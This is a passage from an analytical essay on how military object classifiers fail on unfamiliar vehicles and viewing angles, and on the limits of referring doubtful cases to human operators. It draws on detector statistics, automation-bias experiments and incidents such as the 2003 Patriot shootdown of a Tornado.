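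Shaya calls such errors confident identifications but did not measure stated confidence. If confidence was low for many of them, as it might have been, a system that abstains when its confidence is low would have caught some. The vehicles were civilian, and the gaps varied only in steps of 15°.

A detector might not reveal the problem either. Across all 50 networks Rainey and colleagues trained, accuracy on real images taken near the training elevation ranged from 70% to 87%, but in the small test at 30° it ranged from 11% to 96%. The share of those steep images that the detector passed had practically no correlation with accuracy (0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Neither the detector nor a test at ordinary angles could have identified the networks that still worked at 30°.

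However, operators usually know the viewing angle, and Shaya proposes a rule that uses it. For each type the object might be, the system calculates the gap between the new image's angle and the nearest angle in that type's training images. If the gap is large, the system refers the case to an analyst. The rule requires neither a better network nor a familiarity score. If no type has training images near the new angle, as may have happened in the Air Force test that Simpson described, the system refers every case from that angle.

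When only some types lack images at the angle, the result depends heavily on which types the system checks. If it checks only the type that the network names, the rule misses the errors it is most needed for. In the 45° experiment, the network labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten vehicles as a type that does have images at that angle. The gap for the named type is then zero, so the system refers none of these images. If it checks all 40 types, it finds a gap of 45° for ten of them and refers every image taken at that angle, including the 69% of images of well-covered vehicles that the network had identified correctly. Checking the few most probable types might be a workable compromise, but Shaya did not test any version of the rule.

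The rule also does little to detect new object types. An unlisted vehicle has no training images that could be checked for gaps, so the system refers it only if a listed type that it checks happens to lack images from that angle. An unlisted tank seen from a well-covered angle would pass as familiar.

### What a test can establish

Suppose that a detector misses a share $p$ of unfamiliar objects, meaning that it passes them as familiar. If testers choose $n$ such objects independently, the probability that it misses none is

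$$(1-p)^n$$

If the miss rate is 1%, the probability of no misses in 299 trials is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. So 299 trials without a miss support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, as with the abstaining system described earlier. If there is a single miss, considerably more trials are needed to support the same conclusion.

| Miss rate to rule out | Objects needed with no misses | Objects needed with one miss |
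|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

A detector that misses only 0.1% of unfamiliar objects still has about a 26% chance of failing such a test, because a single miss among the 299 objects is a failure. A detector that flags everything would pass but be useless. Testers therefore have to set the detection threshold before the test and also report how many familiar objects the detector flags.

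The objects must be independent, but 299 images may show fewer than 299 objects. Shaya notes that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Suppose the 299 images show only ten types of vehicle and the detector treats all images of a type alike. The testers then have ten independent results instead of 299, and ten results without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

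The conclusion also applies only to the kinds and proportions of objects that testers sampled. If 290 of the 299 objects are buses and lorries and nine are unlisted tanks, a perfect score still shows that the overall miss rate for that mixture is below 1%. But nine results without a miss show only that the miss rate for the tanks is below about 28%.

Errors in a test collection can make a detector look better or worse than it is. The Prague group compared 11 older collections with smaller samples from which other researchers had removed every photograph containing a listed type. EVA02-L's average false acceptance rate was 22.6% on the full collections and 12.2% on the cleaned samples, so many of its apparent errors were probably correct. Balachandran found that a document test wrongly treated a trained type as new, and offers a check for that fault. The check flags a supposedly new type if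 a classifier with labelled examples separates it almost perfectly but every detector without examples does badly. It identified 18 of 20 deliberately faulty tests and wrongly flagged one of 32 sound ones.

Sampling error is comparatively easy to control, since 655 photographs are enough to keep the 95% margin of error below four percentage points. The Prague group also drew random samples of 655 images from each of the 14 other collections. The false acceptance rate varied much less between samples from the same collection (an average standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the model) than between collections (a spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points). The choice of unfamiliar objects therefore affected the result at least seven times as much as chance did. Once a test has a few hundred images, adding new kinds of vehicle improves it more than adding pictures of the kinds it already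 includes.

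## What happens when the weapon refers a case to a person

Most of the remedies discussed leave doubtful cases to a person. A detector flags an object or an abstaining system gives no answer, and an operator decides what the object is. Referral improves on the classifier only if the case reaches the operator in time and the operator judges it better than the classifier would have.

### A mission of 1,000 objects

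Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects, and 50 of them are of types not on its list. Developers have set the detector's threshold to pass 95% of familiar objects, so it flags 5% of the other 950. The table gives average results for two false acceptance rates from the tests described earlier. One is the best supervised result on the Prague group's difficult photographs, and the other is one model's average on 14 other collections. Both rates come from photographs of everyday things, so they illustrate the arithmetic but do not predict how a weapon would perform.

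| | False acceptance rate 64.4% | False acceptance rate 21.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects flagged | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Unfamiliar objects flagged | 17.8 | 39.4 |
| Total alerts | 65.3 | 86.9 |
| Share of alerts that are truly unfamiliar | 27% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar objects not flagged | 32.2 | 10.6 |
| Share of unflagged objects that are unfamiliar | 3.4% | 1.2% |

With the weaker detector, an operator receives about 65 alerts, and nearly three quarters of them concern familiar objects. About 32 unfamiliar objects pass without an alert, so nobody gets a chance to correct the classifier, and the weapon may attack any of them that it labels as a target. The absence of an alert is also only weak evidence that an object is familiar, because unfamiliar objects make up 3.4% of what the weaker detector passes, compared with 5% of everything the weapon examines.

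The operator's judgement matters more when the detector is better. If operators recognise 60% of the unfamiliar objects that the detector flags, the detector and operators together miss about 39 objects with the weaker detector and 26 with the better one. Perfect operators would reduce these totals to 32 and 11, which is about 7 fewer misses with the weaker detector and 16 fewer with the better one.

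Alerts lose credibility when unfamiliar objects are rare. If only 5 of the 1,000 objects were unfamiliar, there would still be about 50 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are genuine would fall to 3% or 7%. An operator who has just dismissed 30 false alerts may not look very carefully at the next one.

### What a referral needs

The weapon can refer a case only if it has a working link to the operator. An enemy can jam radio signals, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep operating without a link. Referral is therefore especially unreliable in some of the places where armed forces most want autonomy.

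The operator also needs time. If the 1,000 objects appear over one hour, the weaker detector produces an alert every 55 seconds and the better one every 41 seconds. An operator who needs two minutes for each alert can settle 30 in the hour, which leaves 35 unanswered with the weaker detector and 57 with the better one. A 2025 US Air Force exercise illustrates how much faster software can be than people, though the task was to match weapons to targets that people had already identified. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human teams took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options were unworkable, for example because they paired an infrared-guided weapon with cloudy weather, so people still had to check them.

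A late or unclear message can cause worse problems than delay. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical air traffic control system whose recommendations take too long to understand. Controllers may learn to ignore the system, or may follow its recommendations without understanding them.

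Finally, the operator needs information that the classifier lacked. Sometimes general knowledge is enough, as when a clear picture shows a bus. But if the picture is bad, the operator may fail too. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's accuracy fell to chance under the most extreme image distortions. Even a clear picture isn't always enough to identify a close lookalike, since human checkers had wrongly accepted every photograph in the Prague group's collection. For a T-62 that resembles a T-72, the operator may need another sensor, a closer look or a report from someone nearby.

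The American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates the same need, although the error was of a different kind. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported that, according to people briefed on preliminary findings, US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Someone who checks a target against the same intelligence cannot discover the mistake.

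### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a civilian comparison. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, writes that every company in the business relies on remote operators, who either interpret the scene and tell the car how to move or take over the driving. Cummings gives no figures for how often cars request help, how quickly anyone answers or how many cars fail to request help when they should. The comparison therefore supports the claim that these machines need people, but doesn't show that they reliably detect when they need help.

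An accident in San Francisco in late 2023 shows what can go wrong when a machine acts without waiting for help. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over, normally a sensible response to a collision, caused further harm because the software no longer registered the person it had just detected. A remote operator could have prevented the dragging only if the car had stayed still until the operator had looked.

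Cummings thinks weapons move too fast for people to oversee them in the same way. That is convincing for a missile seconds from impact, but less so for a drone that can circle for half an hour. The drone could wait for a person's answer, provided its communications link works and its default is not to attack.

### When nobody answers

A weapon needs a rule for what to do when no one answers a referral. If it attacks after a set delay, a busy operator or a jammed link has the same effect as approval. The table compares three safer defaults.

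| Default | Military cost | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep searching | The target may escape or attack first, and the weapon uses up fuel | The weapon stays armed and may misidentify the next object |
| Return to its unit | The unit loses the rest of the mission, and the flight path may reveal its position | The crew has to recover an armed weapon |
| Self-deactivate | The unit loses the weapon, perhaps over a single doubtful object | The weapon may injure someone as it falls or if its explosive fails to disarm |

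Holding fire makes sense when the doubt is about one object. If the whole operating domain is in question, for instance because the weapon has drifted outside its permitted area, returning or self-deactivating makes more sense. A weapon built for one-way use may not be able to return.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the analyst Larry Lewis's proposal that the machine should bear more of the risk. An uncrewed vehicle could move closer to find out whether a threat is real, even at the risk of being destroyed. Lewis calls this "tactical patience". It is a good argument for an inexpensive drone looking for tanks, because the unit may lose only the drone. It is much weaker for an air defence battery, because the soldiers it protects could die while it waits.

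Caution can also cause accidents. Cummings analysed driverless car crashes in California in 2023 and found that in half of them another vehicle hit the car from behind, typically after it braked for an obstacle that may not have existed. About 30% of crashes between human drivers are rear-end collisions. In war, an opponent can provoke caution on purpose. Unfamiliar camouflage could trigger the detector, and jamming could then prevent the operator from answering. If the weapon holds fire by default, the opponent has neutralised it with little effort.

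These costs put pressure on commanders to loosen the threshold. Suppose that they set it to pass 99% of familiar objects instead of 95%, and that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width. The mission of 1,000 objects would then change as follows:

| | Weaker detector, 95% | Weaker detector, 99% | Better detector, 95% | Better detector, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
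| Total alerts | 65 | 17 | 87 | 37 |
| Share of alerts that are truly unfamiliar | 27% | 44% | 45% | 74% |
| Unfamiliar objects not flagged | 32 | 43 | 11 | 23 |

The looser threshold would look like an improvement to the operators, because they would get far fewer alerts and a larger share of them would be genuine. They would not notice the additional 11 or 12 unfamiliar objects that pass, since those produce no alerts.

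### How people use machine advice

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it without good reason. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each participant had ten tries at deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with seven or ten seconds per try. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

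People relied on the AI more when they were worse at the task. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. People also changed more answers in harder rounds. This is a problem for referral because the objects a weapon refers may also be hard for people to identify, which could make them rely more on the AI. Reliance was highest among people with a moderate background in AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the lowest level of background, 25% at its peak and 16% at the highest level. A little training in AI might therefore increase reliance before further training reduces it, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

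Most of these participants were civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, with 77% correct against 52%, though the estimates adjust for this. They also took part three years later, when people had more experience with AI.

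The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the civilians' 45.1%. Those figures may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say the AI contradicted the participant in these trials. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about the number expected if all their easier rounds with AI advice were counted (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with AI). Some apparent rejections may therefore be cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

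Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. With a weapon, that trust could be misplaced, because even extensive tests are weak evidence about vehicles the testers left out.

### Learning to discount a confident machine

None of those participants saw a percentage with the advice. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people used only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and saw the correct answer after each of 50 trials. The group with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. People can therefore learn to correct for overconfidence fairly quickly.

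This was easier in the experiment than it would be in war. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Operators of a weapon may wait weeks to learn what it hit, or never find out. What they learn also applies only to the conditions in which they learned it. If a classifier is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% in the desert, its operators may learn to read 90% as 60%. They would still trust it far too much in a new region where it is right 25% of the time at that confidence.

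In another group, the AI was more often right when its confidence was low, and 44% of people failed to learn this pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This condition resembles the behavior of some classifiers in the radar tests described earlier, which were more confident about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones.

Studies have found both benefits and harms from showing people an AI's confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that it led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's. This reduced overconfidence in people who were more overconfident than the AI, but people who were overconfident and less confident than the AI became more overconfident. Both results make sense if displayed confidence helps when it is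 accurate. A classifier's confidence is often inaccurate for unfamiliar objects, so a display of 97% confidence may make an operator more certain of a mistake.

### The effect of saying "I don't know"

People may decide differently when they know that a system has abstained, though designers often assume that they decide as they would have done without it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all the photographs. Participants scored 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder.

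Showing people only the AI's label made them less accurate on the photographs it got wrong, which were half of the total by design. They scored 41.9% on these, compared with about 50.6% under the other conditions and 50% for guessing. People who did not see the label also scored lower on these photographs (50.5%) than on those the AI got right (66.3%). An operator is therefore not a fully independent check, because whatever makes an image hard for the classifier may make it hard for a person too.

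Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that abstention can also change the kind of mistake people make. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three common causes. The researchers knew the diagnoses, so they could make the AI withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. In place of each withheld prediction, the clinicians read that the model deferred to them.

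| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the excess of unneeded treatments but not the excess of missed treatments. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. When the AI showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians seem to have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though each had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean that.

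An operator might likewise take "no identification" to mean "not a target", which would protect civilians but put the military at some disadvantage. But an operator who expects an attack might take it to mean "suspicious". The medical results cannot show which reading is more likely, so developers would have to test the message with soldiers. Experience with such tools may help, since missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used them before and by 13 points among the rest. However, Jabbour and colleagues note that the experienced group also contained more physicians.

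### Learning to defer

A system can also learn which cases a person is likely to judge better. In learning to defer, developers collect images with both the correct label and a person's answer, and train the system to estimate from each image who is more likely to be right. If a referral costs $c$, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1, the system should refer image $x$ when

$$P(\text{person right}\mid x) - c > P(\text{classifier right}\mid x)$$

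In this invented example, a referral costs 0.05. The system has learned from images taken at oblique angles:

| Image | Classifier right, estimated | Person right, estimated | System's choice | Classifier right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear oblique view | 96% | 90% | Answers | 96% |
| Vehicle half hidden by trees | 60% | 75% | Refers | 60% |
| View from overhead | 90% | 85% | Answers | 25% |

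The rule works for the hidden vehicle because the training images included others like it. The system has no record of how the classifier or a person performs on the overhead view, and it extrapolates wrongly. An unlisted T-62 with the features of a T-72 would also receive the T-72's estimates, so the system would not refer it to a person.

Bondi and colleagues used a simpler method in which this weakness is easy to see. They looked for the range of AI scores in which people had done better than the AI, subject to a limit on how many images people could review, and referred an image to a person only if its score fell in that range. They estimated that this would reduce the monthly review from about 109,000 images to 1,000, and from 302 hours to at most three. That reduction makes the method attractive for camera traps, but the system never refers an object that the classifier misidentifies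 with high confidence, because the object's score is outside the range.

The estimate of human accuracy can also go out of date. It usually comes from people who worked without an AI, but in the experiments above, a message from the AI changed how accurate people were. Fatigue, darkness or fear could change their accuracy further.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators accepted the classification and fired in self-defence.

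Patriot sorted objects by set criteria rather than with a learned classifier, so the case is evidence about operators, not about neural networks. The operators were not solely responsible. The Register (2004) reported that the British inquiry listed the broadness of those criteria among the contributing factors. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that the accident had no single cause.

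The crew lacked most of what a person needs to correct a machine. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not work. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace and could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They also believed a missile was coming towards them, so waiting seemed dangerous.

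Friendly aircraft were far more common than enemy missiles. Brookings cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If a system examined each sortie once and mistook one in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms. Even if it also detected all nine missiles, 82% of its warnings would be wrong. Operators who had prepared for heavy missile attacks had little reason to expect most warnings to be wrong.

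In another incident in the same war, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A later study by Lewis found that the operator had approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who helped study these incidents and wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

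The Army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. According to Brookings, crews could still engage anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually did. The system's own classification helps to determine which rule applies, so an aircraft that the system mistook for an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado, could still fall under the rule for missiles.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

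### Approving every strike by hand

One way to avoid relying on flags is to have a person approve every strike. All the Ukrainian drone companies that Air Force Times interviewed work this way. Ihor Matviyuk, director of one such company, Aero Center, said the operator always commands the final attack, to protect civilians.

In the mission of 1,000 objects, manual approval would give a person a chance to stop attacks on the 32 unfamiliar objects that the detector missed. But each object would reach that person with a confident label and no alert. Researchers call a failure to act because a machine gave no warning an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors, because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Their figure of 8.3% for wrong advice may also be too favourable here, because the cadets had to make their own identification before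 they saw the AI's, whereas an operator who approves targets usually sees the machine's label first.

Developers could reverse that order, so that the operator identifies the object before seeing the label and its percentage. The wildlife experiment supports hiding the label, at least for images on which the AI is unreliable. Identifying the object first would take longer, and an operator who cannot tell a T-62 from a T-72 would still approve some wrong attacks.

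Armed forces that require manual approval also lose much of what they want from autonomy, because the weapon cannot attack without a working link and an available operator. Matviyuk, whose company keeps a person in charge of every strike today, said it was working on autonomous functions that would leave drone operators with less and less to do.
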